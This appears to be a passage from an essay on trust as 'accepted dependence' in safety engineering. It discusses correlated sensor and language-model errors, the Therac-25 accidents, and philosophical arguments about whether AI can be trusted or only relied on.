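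Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to programs drawn from one population. If two kinds of model find different inputs difficult, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the variance gives way to a covariance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is small if inputs that are hard for one kind of model are not especially hard for the other. It can be negative, in which case the two models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the main argument for combining different sensors. Darkness makes a pedestrian hard for a camera to see but has little effect on lidar, which supplies its own light.

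Real sensors still have difficulties in common. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same drives and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7 percent and the lidar detector 15.6 percent. If these misses were independent, 2.9 percent of the objects would have escaped both detectors, but 5.2 percent did. Among pedestrians at all distances, including many who were far away or partly hidden, 37 percent escaped both detectors, compared with the 29 percent expected if misses were independent. The figures depend on the detectors and on how closely a box has to match an object to count as a detection. Even so, the camera detector found two-thirds of the nearby objects that the lidar detector missed, so the second sensor helped considerably.

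Some causes of failure affect several sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, which makes safety violations much more frequent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that calibration faults can shift the sensors' measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears to work normally. Software delays can also spoil the sensor data before the car combines it.

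Different training data and tasks should also reduce shared errors. A model trained in another city may have had more umbrellas in its training images, and a guard that only detects obstacles has a different task. Zimmermann and colleagues' results give this some support. A monitor that used only DINO's features raised the share of people found in accepted images to 69.1 percent, while combining them with the detector's own features raised it to 84.5 percent. These results are about predicting misses, though, so they don't measure how often two differently trained detectors fail together.

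Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models that shared a developer or a basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even with different developers and designs, which suggests that better models may not be more diverse.

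*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

These shared errors make it less reliable to use one language model to check another, which is a common practice. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

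## Trust defined as accepted dependence

If one language model checks another but the two share most of their mistakes, developers are nearly as exposed to the first model's errors as they would be without the check, even if they feel safer. One engineering definition of trust, accepted dependence, is based on this exposure rather than on opinions about the model.

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", where the dependence of system A on system B is "the extent to which System A's dependability is (or would be) affected" by system B's. A system can be a piece of software, a person or an organisation, so in this sense a planner can trust a detector, and a passenger can trust a car.

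One component, A, can depend on another, B, to varying degrees. At one extreme, any failure of B makes A fail, and at the other, no failure of B can make A fail. An earlier definition distinguished only between needing another component's correct service and not needing it. A definition with degrees suits a pedestrian detector better, because the detector makes errors constantly and what matters is how many of them affect the car's driving.

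The 2004 paper gives no formula for the degree, but one is easy to construct for the example car. Let m be the chance that the detector finds a person too late, and g the chance that the guard then also fails to stop the car in time. The car brakes too late with probability m × g. If m goes up by some amount, this probability goes up by g times that amount, so g can serve as a measure of how much the car depends on the detector. It is 1 for a car without a guard and 0.01 for a car whose guard catches 99 percent of the detector's misses. (These figures are invented, like all the example car's.)

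If B is not dependable enough for A's needs, engineers can improve B, make A depend on it less, or add fault tolerance. If they do none of these, somebody accepts the dependence. Avižienis and colleagues describe acceptance as a judgement, by A or on A's behalf, that the level of dependence is acceptable. The judgement may be explicit, as in a contract between a car maker and the supplier of its detector, or implicit, "even unthinking". It may also be unwilling, when A has no alternative to B.

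### Reading trust from a design

The idea of an unthinking judgement is strange. The same paper avoids this difficulty by measuring A's trust in B as the extent to which A fails to provide means of tolerating B's failures, which requires no knowledge of anyone's state of mind. In the example car, this measure is again g.

Under this measure, the word "accepted" excludes very little. Once a system is in use, every dependence without a backup counts as accepted, even if nobody noticed it. The word matters more during design, when engineers can work out how far a car would depend on a proposed detector and reject that dependence before anyone drives the car.

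The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, depended more on software than its predecessor, the Therac-20. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. The manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six known accidents exposed patients to massive overdoses, and some of the patients died.

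The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognised the related problems in its software until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-25 depended on its software much more than the Therac-20 did.

The interlocks also made the older software look better than it was. Anyone who judged the software by the number of injured patients might have concluded that the interlocks were an unnecessary expense. An effective backup can therefore lead people to remove it.

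AECL's acceptance was partly explicit. Its March 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. But the analysis excluded any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL had therefore examined and accepted its dependence on the computer's hardware but left its dependence on the program largely unexamined.

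When engineers apply the measure, they have to count the failures that a backup actually prevents, because a diagram of the car would show the same box labelled "guard" however many that is. A guard that works poorly in the same heavy rain as the detector, like the one in the earlier example, leaves g at about 0.18 instead of 0.01, so the car's designers trust the detector eighteen times as much as they believe they do. If the guard gets its distances from the detector's own list, g is close to 1.

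### Accepted dependability

People often use "trust" instead to mean the judgement that a system is dependable enough, which can be called accepted dependability. This concerns the quality of system B, whereas accepted dependence concerns A's exposure to B.

Accepting dependence on a system is easily confused with believing that the system is dependable. McDermott's *A Systems Engineering Process to address Trust in Computing Systems and AI* cites the 2004 paper but describes trust as dependence together with "the acceptance that the other system is also dependable". Under that wording, nobody can trust a system they consider poor, although the original definition expressly allows this.

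*Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) comes from MAFTIA, a European project on systems that stay secure even when some attacks succeed. It calls a component trusted if there is "an accepted dependence" on it, and treats trustworthiness as nearly a synonym for dependability. The paper separates trust from trustworthiness so that some engineers can design a protocol that assumes a component has certain properties, while others build the component and show that it has them.

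Yet they also write that components in MAFTIA are trusted to the extent that designers, testers or users perceive them as trustworthy, and they measure this trust by how often the assumption about a component's failures holds. This measures accepted dependability rather than accepted dependence, because an assumption that holds 99 percent of the time gets the same score whether the design has a complete backup or none.

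Four imaginary cases separate the readings:

| Case | Accepted dependence | Accepted dependability |
|---|---|---|
| A patient thinks her ventilator is poor, but her insurer pays for no other | High, unwilling | None |
| An engineer rates a detector highly but backs it up fully | None | High |
| A driver has never wondered whether the brakes might fail | High, unthinking | No judgement |
| A clinic buys a machine without evidence that it is safe, and nothing goes wrong | High | High, without grounds |

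The patient depends less on the ventilator if her family keeps a hand-operated pump by the bed and knows how to use it, although her opinion of the ventilator stays the same. Most people would say that she never trusted the ventilator and merely had to use it, and that the engineer does trust the detector. Under the definition of trust as accepted dependence, the patient trusts the ventilator and the engineer does not trust the detector, so this sense of "trust" is best treated as a technical term. Philosophers who think that trust involves goodwill would object to the definition for further reasons.

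The engineer's case also shows that a design is limited evidence of trust. She may have added the backup because a regulation requires one. A backup may be missing because it costs too much or because nobody knows how to build one, so its absence does not show that the designers think well of the component.

Under both readings, there is trust in the clinic's case, and the clinic's good luck does not change that. Therac-25 machines had operated since 1983, apparently without incident, before the first known overdose in June 1985. Clinics depended on the software as much during those years as on the day of the overdose. The National Academies committee sees a similar danger in machine learning, where the speed of development can lead people to presume that a system performs well until it demonstrably fails. Neither reading provides a way to judge whether the clinic had enough evidence.

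### An apparent circle

The definitions of dependability, trust and dependence seem circular. The original definition explains dependability in terms of justified trust, trust is accepted dependence, and dependence is explained in terms of dependability. To judge whether the detector is dependable, we must therefore ask whether the car's makers could justifiably accept the car's dependence on it. But we can't explain that dependence without already using the idea of the detector's dependability.

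Explaining the detector's dependability by the car's, and the car's by that of the transport system it serves, leads to an endless series of explanations. The definitions also remain circular, because the explanation of how much the car depends on the detector still refers to the detector's own dependability.

The alternative definition, which sets limits on the frequency and severity of failures, does break the circle, because it mentions neither trust nor dependence. Suppose that a regulator permits the example car to brake too late in one encounter in a million. Engineers estimate from tests that g is 0.01. The detector may then miss at most

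10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁴,

or one person in 10,000 encounters. In a car with no guard, g is 1 and the limit for the detector is one in a million. A detector that misses one person in 50,000 is therefore dependable enough for the car with the guard but not for the other. This gives a precise meaning to a remark by Avižienis and colleagues, that a system's dependability should suffice for the dependence placed on it.

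The calculation works because g relates one failure rate to another. If dependence instead meant the effect of whether the detector is dependable, engineers would need the detector's limit to find g, and g to find the limit. The limit for the whole car also has to be set independently of trust. If the regulator permitted whatever failure rate people were willing to trust, dependability would again be defined in terms of trust.

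Both definitions still use "acceptable", but in dependability it applies to failures, and in trust it applies to exposure to a system. Passengers can therefore trust an undependable car without contradiction if they accept a ride in one whose failures exceed the regulator's limit.

The alternative definition avoids the circularity and gives engineers a limit they can calculate with, but it no longer requires that trust be justified. A detector that stays within that limit only by luck therefore counts as dependable, even though nobody could justifiably trust it.

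### How a guard changes trust

In the example car, adding the guard lowers the car's trust in its detector from 1 to 0.01. The technical notes *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) list diversity and defence in depth as ways "to reduce the trust needed for specific ML components".

Passengers who hear about the guard will probably say that they trust the car more. By trust they mean accepted dependability, and in that sense their greater trust is justified. But their accepted dependence on the car has not changed, because they have no new protection if the car itself fails. An engineer who reports less trust and a passenger who reports more can both be right about the same modification.

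The guard has only partly taken over the trust that the detector lost. If the guard overlooks someone, it usually makes no difference, because the detector finds all but one person in 10,000. In operation, the car therefore depends very little on the guard's catching any particular pedestrian. But if the engineers give the detector no credit in their safety argument, that argument depends completely on the guard.

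The car also depends completely on the guard not to brake needlessly, because no other component can overrule it. Trust in a component can therefore vary with the kind of failure. Veríssimo and colleagues allow for this by defining trust as reliance on particular properties. A planner might depend entirely on receiving a list from the detector ten times a second, but only slightly on the list being complete.

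Trusting components less costs money because it requires extra hardware. MAFTIA includes protocols in which a group of computers reaches agreement without relying on any particular member, even if some members behave in arbitrary ways. To tolerate f such members, the group needs more than 3f in total, so tolerating one takes four computers and tolerating two takes seven. The project also built a few small components that the rest of the system could trust, which allowed more efficient protocols. Leveson and Turner observed companies responding to the same incentive less carefully, deciding that hardware interlocks and backups were not worth the expense.

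### What people accept when outputs vary

Each time the planner acts on a list of pedestrians, it relies on a single answer that nobody has judged. The engineers made their judgement beforehand, so they could only judge how the answers turn out over many occasions. To do that, they need to know more than the failure rate.

Suppose that a hospital uses a language model to summarise medical records, and accepts that 2 percent of the summaries will omit a drug allergy. (These figures are invented too.) If every run carries the same independent risk, a doctor who reads two summaries of each record will find the allergy missing from both in

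0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

of cases, or one in 2,500. If the model always omits the allergy from the same 2 percent of records, reading another summary achieves nothing. The rate for a single summary is the same in both situations, but the doctor's dependence on it, given that there is another to read, is 0.02 in one and 1 in the other. What the hospital has accepted is a distribution, meaning the way failures spread over runs and over patients.

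Retraining adds another source of variation. A fleet owner who agrees to install every new detector overnight accepts whatever the training process may produce. Say that nine versions in ten miss one person in 20,000 and the tenth misses one in 2,000. The average is

0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.000095,

just within a limit of one in 10,000. But a fleet that gets the bad version will miss people five times as often as the limit allows, for as long as that version is installed. An owner who wants each version to meet the limit has to write that into the agreement, because a limit on the average does not require it.

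The acceptable failure rate also depends on how severe the failure is. In a safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL used a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software events, based on the software's past performance. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* objects that this is like assigning one rate to every possible failure of a car. A clinic that accepts a frozen screen at 10⁻⁴ per hour has no reason to accept a massive overdose at the same rate, though both may be software events.

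In practice, nobody can examine a whole distribution for a learned component. The nearest workable substitute is to set separate limits for the worst kinds of failure, for the groups of people engineers have thought to distinguish, and for each installed version. The people who approve the component accept, without thinking about it, whatever those limits leave out.

### Systems that people can refuse to use

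Sommerville, Dewsbury and colleagues (2004) argue in *Dependability and Trust in Organisational and Domestic Computer Systems* that the technical model suits organisations, where operators are trained and must use the system provided. At home, people decide for themselves whether and how to use a device. Even a communication aid that works perfectly gives no help if its elderly owner leaves it in a drawer because it doesn't fit in a pocket.

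They therefore want "dependability of use" in addition to dependability in use, and add acceptability, fitness for purpose and adaptability to the usual attributes. They were criticizing an earlier definition, in which dependability justifies reliance on a system, not the phrase "accepted dependence". But a definition of trust that uses the same tradition's idea of dependability may have the same problem.

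One criticism, from Sommerville and colleagues, is that the technical model can call a useless system dependable if it meets its specification. Their example is a voice-activated alarm that works until an accident weakens its owner's voice. Avižienis and colleagues, however, would count this as a failure, because service can fail when the specification describes the system's function badly.

Engineers can treat the aid in the drawer differently, by drawing the system boundary around the person and the aid together. This larger system is unavailable whenever the aid is out of reach. Sommerville and colleagues say much the same, so here they and the taxonomy disagree mainly about which system to consider. Defining trust as accepted dependence sensibly implies that nobody trusts the aid, however highly its owner rates it, because nobody depends on it.

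A harder problem remains, because people are often the backup. In a car that expects its driver to take over, g depends on whether the driver is watching, and the driver's attention may depend on how good the automation seems. Suppose that a new detector misses one person in 50,000 instead of one in 10,000, but that drivers relax and catch only half of its misses instead of 90 percent. Late braking then happens with probability

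0.00002 × 0.5 = 0.00001,

exactly as before, since 0.0001 × 0.1 is also 0.00001. Here, more accepted dependability has produced more accepted dependence and used up the whole benefit of the better detector.

Sommerville and colleagues also doubt that the ideas of fault, error and failure apply to people. They watched air traffic controllers deliberately put aircraft on a collision course, knowing they would separate the aircraft before any danger arose. An engineer who counted these moments as errors would misjudge the controllers. The measure of trust can still include people, but somebody has to observe how they work, because a written procedure will not give a reliable value for g.

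### Dependence for a purpose

*On the Relation of Instrumental Dependence*, by Biccheri, Borgo and Ferrario, starts from people's goals rather than failures. In its relation ID(x, y, z, w), an agent x depends on y, which may be another agent or an artefact, to take part in an action or event z that satisfies x's goal w. For example, a passenger depends on the detector to find people in the road so that the ride harms nobody.

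The engineering definition applies to two pieces of software as readily as to two people. Engineers need this breadth because they have to know how failures spread through a car, and failures spread from the detector to the planner whether or not the planner has intentions. This answers a seemingly serious objection from the account on which only a being with intentions can depend on or trust something. On that account, the planner cannot depend on the detector, let alone trust it. Where a goal is important, engineers can name the person whose goal it is.

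Instrumental dependence includes the task and the goal, which "A depends on B" leaves out. A statement of trust in a detector is incomplete without them, because the same detector might be good enough to turn on a porch light when someone approaches but not to drive a car. However, the relation has no degrees. The passenger either depends on the detector for a safe ride or does not, so the relation would not reflect the addition of a guard.

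Biccheri and colleagues argue that trust requires more than instrumental dependence. It also involves a plan, in which the agent weighs beliefs, needs and expectations. Finally, trust involves vulnerability, which grows with the value of the goal. They conclude that trustworthiness and dependability are the same property, and that this property is broader than reliability. The engineers also defined dependability more broadly than reliability.

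Avižienis and colleagues would call the attitude of a driver who never thinks about the brakes unthinking trust. Biccheri and colleagues discuss the similar case of climbers who have stopped questioning their ropes, but call the attitude "confidence" because it lacks the explicit reasoning that trust involves. Their position is not quite settled, since they say that instrumental dependence presupposes a plan but count this unquestioning attitude as a form of it. "Unthinking trust" is the more useful term for safety work, because auditors most need to find the dependences that nobody has thought about.

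### What each reading is good for

Accepted dependence is the better definition of trust for examining a design. An auditor can ask what would happen if each component of the example car failed, and list the failures that nothing would catch. The list does not depend on how confident the designers say they are. A similar audit of the Therac-25 in 1983 would have listed failures of its software.

Accepted dependability is better for describing people's choices. It helps explain why a hospital buys one machine and not another, or why a driver stops watching the road. Interviews and surveys can measure it, but a survey could not measure how many of a detector's misses a guard will catch. Instrumental dependence is most useful for writing down a claim, because the writer has to state who is relying on the component and for what.

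Confusing the two meanings of trust can lead to bad policy. Governments and companies often say they want to increase trust in AI. If trust means accepted dependability, this is a reasonable aim, provided the systems deserve it. If it means accepted dependence, the quickest way to increase it is to remove the backups. The National Academies committee wants people to know the risks and benefits of these systems, and does not ask the public to trust them broadly.

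## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers would say that accepted dependence is only reliance, not trust. Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will perform. On this view, engineers who accept a planner's dependence on a detector are relying on the detector. People rely on seat belts and tide tables in the same way, and it would not be sensible to expect an apology from a seat belt that jams.

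The distinction owes most to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She starts from the problem that she cannot always guard her stamp collection, so she must sometimes leave it with somebody who could neglect it or steal from it. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her definition of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". "Accepted vulnerability" is close to "accepted dependence", the engineering definition of trust. The rest of Baier's definition has no counterpart there, because a detector has no will.

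According to Baier, a failure can betray someone who trusted but only disappoint someone who relied. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) recounts the usual example, in which the people of Königsberg supposedly planned part of their day around Immanuel Kant's punctual walks. If Kant had stayed in bed one morning, he would have upset their plans without betraying anyone, because he had never owed them a walk. The example also shows that people can merely rely on one another, so the difference between trust and reliance is not simply whether we depend on a person or a thing.

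Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier's lectures, *Trust*, include a usually unspoken belief in the other person's goodwill and competence, and a feeling that people notice mainly when it is missing, as in an unsafe neighbourhood. *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (Jones, 1996) adds that the trusted person should be moved by the thought that somebody is counting on them. In Hardin's account, as Ferrario summarises it, trust rests on a belief about how the other party's interests relate to one's own. A customer might trust a shopkeeper who needs repeat business without believing that the shopkeeper likes them.

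### Ryan's argument against trusting AI

The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used the distinction to argue that nobody can correctly trust an AI system. He was objecting to a European Commission expert group, whose 2019 guidelines applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. His argument has five steps:

1. Trusting someone takes more than having confidence in them, believing them competent and being vulnerable to what they do. They must also be capable of betrayal and act from the right motive.
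2. That motive is either goodwill, which requires feelings, or a commitment to do what one ought to do, which requires moral responsibility.
3. AI has no feelings and cannot bear moral responsibility.
4. Some theorists speak of trust whenever one party predicts that another will perform, whatever the motive. AI can meet this standard, but it is a standard for reliance.
5. People can therefore rely on AI, but any trust they place in it is misplaced.

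Ryan accepts that people feel trust towards machines, but he considers it "misplaced" because machines are not suitable objects of trust. He wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. Today's conversational systems can do far more, but that does not refute the third premise, which concerns feelings and responsibility.

To support the fourth premise, Ryan borrows an example about an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour but do not trust him, and if he later mistreated them, he would disappoint them without betraying them. Conversely, enemies who sign a peace treaty may trust each other despite terrible records. Both examples support the claim that, between people, prediction and trust can each exist without the other. They give less support to the claim that prediction can never count as trust,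 which is the claim Ryan's opponents dispute.

The second premise offers two possible motives, feelings and responsibility, and Ryan's own examples suggest that responsibility matters more. He allows that people can trust a company such as eBay. A company has no feelings, so either people are really trusting its employees, or being able to answer for one's actions can be enough. The second reading is more useful for a driverless car, because a pedestrian needs a manufacturer that answers for its detector, whether or not anyone there feels warmly towards pedestrians.

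*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) summarises a similar argument about medicine that Hatherley made in 2020. We rely on a doctor when we predict what the doctor will do, and trust one when we judge what the doctor ought to do. A diagnostic program is under no obligations, so Hatherley concludes that the pursuit of trustworthy AI "represents a notable conceptual misunderstanding". Durán and Pozzi also report DeCamp and Tilburt's worry that people who speak of trusting software because it is accurate may come to value doctors for accuracy alone.

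Al argues in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that trust has a function that is absent between people and AI. According to Viehoff, Al means that trusting people can motivate them to do what they are trusted to do. In engineering terms, accepting dependence on a colleague may make the colleague more dependable, but a detector with fixed weights will miss just as many pedestrians whether or not anyone depends on it.

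Ryan also argues that companies are responsible for the harm their products cause, even when a product behaves in ways its designers did not foresee. This is a reply to writers who claim that nobody controls a learning system well enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan says it would be absurd for a car maker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions, and warns that calling the car trustworthy makes this excuse easier by presenting the car as a party that could itself be at fault.

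### What the defenders of trust in AI deny

Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2022) dispute the third premise in *Intentional machines*. They defend trust in medical AI by attributing agency to it in a weak sense. According to Durán and Pozzi, the paper models this agency on a type of key that cannot be removed from the lock until the door is locked, and so helps make people lock up. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support the obligations that trust involves, and they seem right, because nobody could hold the key responsible for a burglary.

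Viehoff questions the status of the first two premises. He argues that philosophers are choosing what the word "trust" should mean as well as discovering what trust is, so they should ask which concept would serve people best. In his view, a good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help to explain cooperation, account for the feelings that follow a breach of trust, and make sense of distrust.

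In Viehoff's view, a concept of trust that covers machines can pass all four if trust means relying on something without questioning whether it will do what is expected. Distrust is then the urge to keep checking. The weakness of this concept is that it implies the people of Königsberg trusted Kant as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would appear. A concept limited to beings with motives has the opposite weakness, because it leaves us without a word for the difference between using a navigation app warily and planning one's day around it. Viehoff favors neither concept, provided everyone knows which one they are using.

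People may not know which concept of trust they are using. They might apply the broad concept to a machine while keeping the associations of the narrow one, such as goodwill and shared responsibility. Viehoff cites evidence on both sides. In one study, people who thought they could judge AI systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy were no more likely than others to assign those systems full moral responsibility. Other research found younger adults more likely than older ones to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seems autonomous.

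Viehoff thinks the broad concept of trust may be worth keeping, even if it is likely to cause some confusion, because people need to be able to distrust machines. If trust never applies to a machine, distrust does not apply either, and people can only decide not to rely on it. He wants the public to respond more strongly than that to opaque technology that large companies more or less force on them. This is a good reason to keep the word "distrust" in public debate, but the anger he wants to preserve is better directed at the company. Resentment towards the machine would encourage the shift of responsibility that Ryan fears.

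Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, can accept all of Ryan's premises about trust between people, but they deny that trust in AI has to follow the same model. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, had called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and colleagues answer that there are two notions of trust with a common core. In both, the trusted party must be reliable, and something beyond reliability must reassure a person who is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

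Between people, trust may add a moral obligation to reliance. Someone who climbs an old ladder counts on the colleague holding it to be attentive, and also not to let go on purpose. For trust in AI, Zanotti and colleagues add features such as fairness, transparency, human oversight and respect for users' autonomy. They take these from the European guidelines, in which technical robustness and safety is only one of seven requirements. Their example is software that matches doctors at detecting skin cancer in tests but performs significantly worse on dark skin.

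Engineers could describe that example without mentioning trust, since a system that misses more cancers in one group is less reliable for that group. Oversight and explanations are better evidence for the view that trust involves more than reliability. The comparison with the ladder is still loose, because the colleague has a reason to hold on, namely an obligation. A program's fairness may show that its makers had reasons, but it doesn't give the program any.

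Ferrario rejects the argument's premise that trust is reliance plus something extra. He treats trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. Other things being equal, people trust a system more when they spend less effort checking it or are more confident that it will succeed. He can cite Baier herself, who wrote in 2013 that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits".

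Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for COVID-19 in X-ray images. Bob and his colleagues follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob also studies the technical documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He relies on the system as well as his colleagues do, but trusts it less. What he learns may later justify checking it less. Ferrario therefore calls an AI system trustworthy if its capabilities give people reasons to rely on it with a high level of trust.

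Ferrario's measure is close to the engineering measure of trust, which depends on how many of a component's failures nothing else would catch. But the two differ when monitoring takes effort and catches nothing. Suppose the example car, whose figures are all invented, carries a safety driver who watches the road for the whole trip. Braking must begin within 1.6 seconds of a pedestrian coming into view 40 metres ahead. If the driver waits one second to see whether the car will brake and then takes 1.5 seconds to react, the driver brakes too late. Constant watching means little trust in the detector by Ferrario's measure, but trust is complete by the engineering measure because the driver catches none of the detector's misses. Safety engineers need the engineering measure, while Ferrario's is better suited to studying how doctors spend their time.

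Durán and Pozzi object to an earlier form of this view, which Ferrario developed with two colleagues. They ask why reliance should need constant monitoring when trust does not, since people often rely on things without thinking about them. Ferrario's newer version largely avoids the objection because reliance no longer requires any particular amount of checking. The newer version does not explain betrayal, but Ferrario does not intend it to.

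Durán and Pozzi do not settle what trust requires beyond reliance. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the person or thing trusted. Zholia Alemi's patients very likely trusted her, although she practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for over twenty years without medical qualifications. For AI, Durán and Pozzi want researchers to establish reliability before they ask whether morally loaded trust is possible. Researchers can do so by explaining how the system reaches its answers or by collecting indirect evidence: its technical performance, its fit with scientific practice, and whether its results survive debate among experts. Durán and Pozzi concede that a system can count as reliable on such evidence and still classify a patient with cancer as healthy.

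### Where the betrayal lies

If a car's brake line bursts even though the manufacturer tested it properly and a garage inspected it on time, the driver may curse the car, but nobody has betrayed anyone. Viehoff tries to find a milder feeling that both people and objects can cause. When a student he trusted to attend an online meeting doesn't show up, he is annoyed, but "betrayed" would be far too strong a word. He suggests that the milder and more serious cases share a sudden reversal of expectations, which a violinist also feels when a bow fails during a concert. That may be accurate psychology, but the driver would be just as surprised if the mechanic had faked the inspection, so the surprise would not help an accident investigator determine which of the two happened.

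In the second case, the maker of a pedestrian detector finds in its own tests that the detector misses one wheelchair user in five. It publishes only the average miss rate of 2 percent, and a car with this detector later hits a man in a wheelchair. The detector did what its weights made it do, and would have done the same if the maker had been honest. The maker betrayed the car's owner and the regulator by concealing the test result. They would have been deceived about what they were accepting even if the car had never met a wheelchair user.

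The injured man may never have heard of the maker, let alone trusted it, so "betrayal" describes the wrong done to him less well than the wrong done to the regulator. The maker is no less to blame for his injuries, so blame does not require that someone's trust was broken.

The concealment also complicates Durán and Pozzi's approach of assessing reliability first and honesty afterwards. Outsiders cannot follow that order, because much of the evidence about a detector's reliability comes from its maker. Developers also cannot always foresee what a learning system will do, as Durán and Pozzi point out, so a maker that searched carefully and missed the problem has not betrayed anyone. It may still owe compensation.

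In the third case, a conversational system tells a lonely user, "I care about you, and you can tell me anything." The user confides a medical problem, and the company sells the conversation to an advertiser. The user's attitude may fully meet Jones's conditions, because the user expects the system to be moved by being counted on. Ryan's view rightly implies that this trust was misplaced from the start, but calling it misplaced sounds like a criticism of the user, when the company built and sold a product that invited the mistake.

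Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, calls it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong. The company encouraged users' trust through its product and then betrayed it. It might reply that no employee wrote the sentence, which came out of training. This would be a fair excuse on the first day, but not after the company had read the transcripts, seen how users responded and left the system unchanged.

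The main positions classify the user's relation to the machine differently in each case:

| Case | Ryan | Zanotti and colleagues | Ferrario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst brake line | Reliance | Reliance | High trust, if the driver hardly ever checks the brakes |
| Detector with hidden defects | Reliance on the detector, trust in its maker | Trust in a detector that did not deserve it | High trust without good reasons |
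| Conversational system | Misplaced trust | Trust in a system that did not deserve it | High trust, if the user stops checking |

Zanotti and colleagues agree with Ryan on the first row because they do not want separate notions of trust for lifts and thermostats. They reserve trust in machines for AI, which often works without human guidance and in ways that people cannot follow. The machine is not to blame in any of these cases under any of the three positions.

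### What depends on the answer

Since the positions agree about guilt, the choice between "trust" and "reliance" matters less for blame than Ryan suggests. Courts and regulators can hold a maker responsible without deciding whether anyone trusted its product. His warning is still good advice about language, because a company under pressure will use any excuse it can find in the words it has chosen.

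Ryan fears that makers will pass responsibility to the machine. The engineering definition of trust as "accepted dependence" carries a different risk, which is that makers could try to pass responsibility to the passenger, arguing that the passenger accepted the dependence by getting in. The 2004 definition makes this easier because it counts even unthinking and unwilling acceptance. But the definition describes how exposed someone is, so nobody should read it as a waiver.

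The dispute matters more for the wording of rules. Ryan wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase. Zanotti and colleagues object that "reliable" would leave out fairness and oversight, and that broadening the word's meaning to include them could turn moral questions into design problems for technicians. A rule can avoid both difficulties by stating a specific requirement. "The maker must publish the miss rate for wheelchair users" would have exposed the hidden defect, whereas a duty to build a trustworthy detector leaves room for argument about whether 2 percent on average is good enough. The European guidelines include a specific requirement for conversational systems, which is that AI should not present itself to users as human.

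Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues make a related criticism of health policy in *Before and beyond trust*. Public bodies and technology companies have treated public doubts about medical AI as a "public trust deficit", but the paper argues that making trust the basis of the public's relationship with this technology is ineffective at best. In the case of the hidden defects, a campaign to raise trust would have made matters worse.

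The philosophical objections don't affect the calculations behind the engineering definition of trust. A guard would reduce the car's dependence on its detector by the same amount even if engineers called the result something else. The objections are to the word "trust", and Ryan is right that it misleads people who take it to imply goodwill.

However, "reliance" would be a poor replacement for "trust", because to rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform. A pedestrian who has not noticed an approaching car assumes nothing about its detector, but still depends on it for safety. The definition's own phrase, "accepted dependence", is accurate. Outside technical papers that define their terms, engineers would do better to use that phrase and keep "trust" for the people and companies involved.

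The second case does reveal a gap in the definition that a new label would not close. Under the definition, a regulator who approves a detector has accepted a dependence, whether the regulator saw the true test results or relied on concealed or falsified ones. Engineers who record that somebody accepted a dependence therefore also need to record what that person knew at the time.

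## When trust is warranted

A regulator deceived by falsified test results has still accepted the car's dependence on its detector, because acceptance depends only on the regulator. Whether that acceptance is warranted also depends on how well the detector really performs and whether that performance influenced the regulator's decision.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, build their account of trust around this influence. In their sense, a person trusts an AI system by believing that it can keep a particular contract and by accepting vulnerability to what it does. The contract is whatever behaviour the person expects, such as accuracy or equal treatment of different groups. Nobody needs to have signed it, but people must state it explicitly before they can discuss the trust. Vulnerability means that the person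 sees a bad outcome as possible. (Whether this attitude is trust in the moral sense makes no difference here.)

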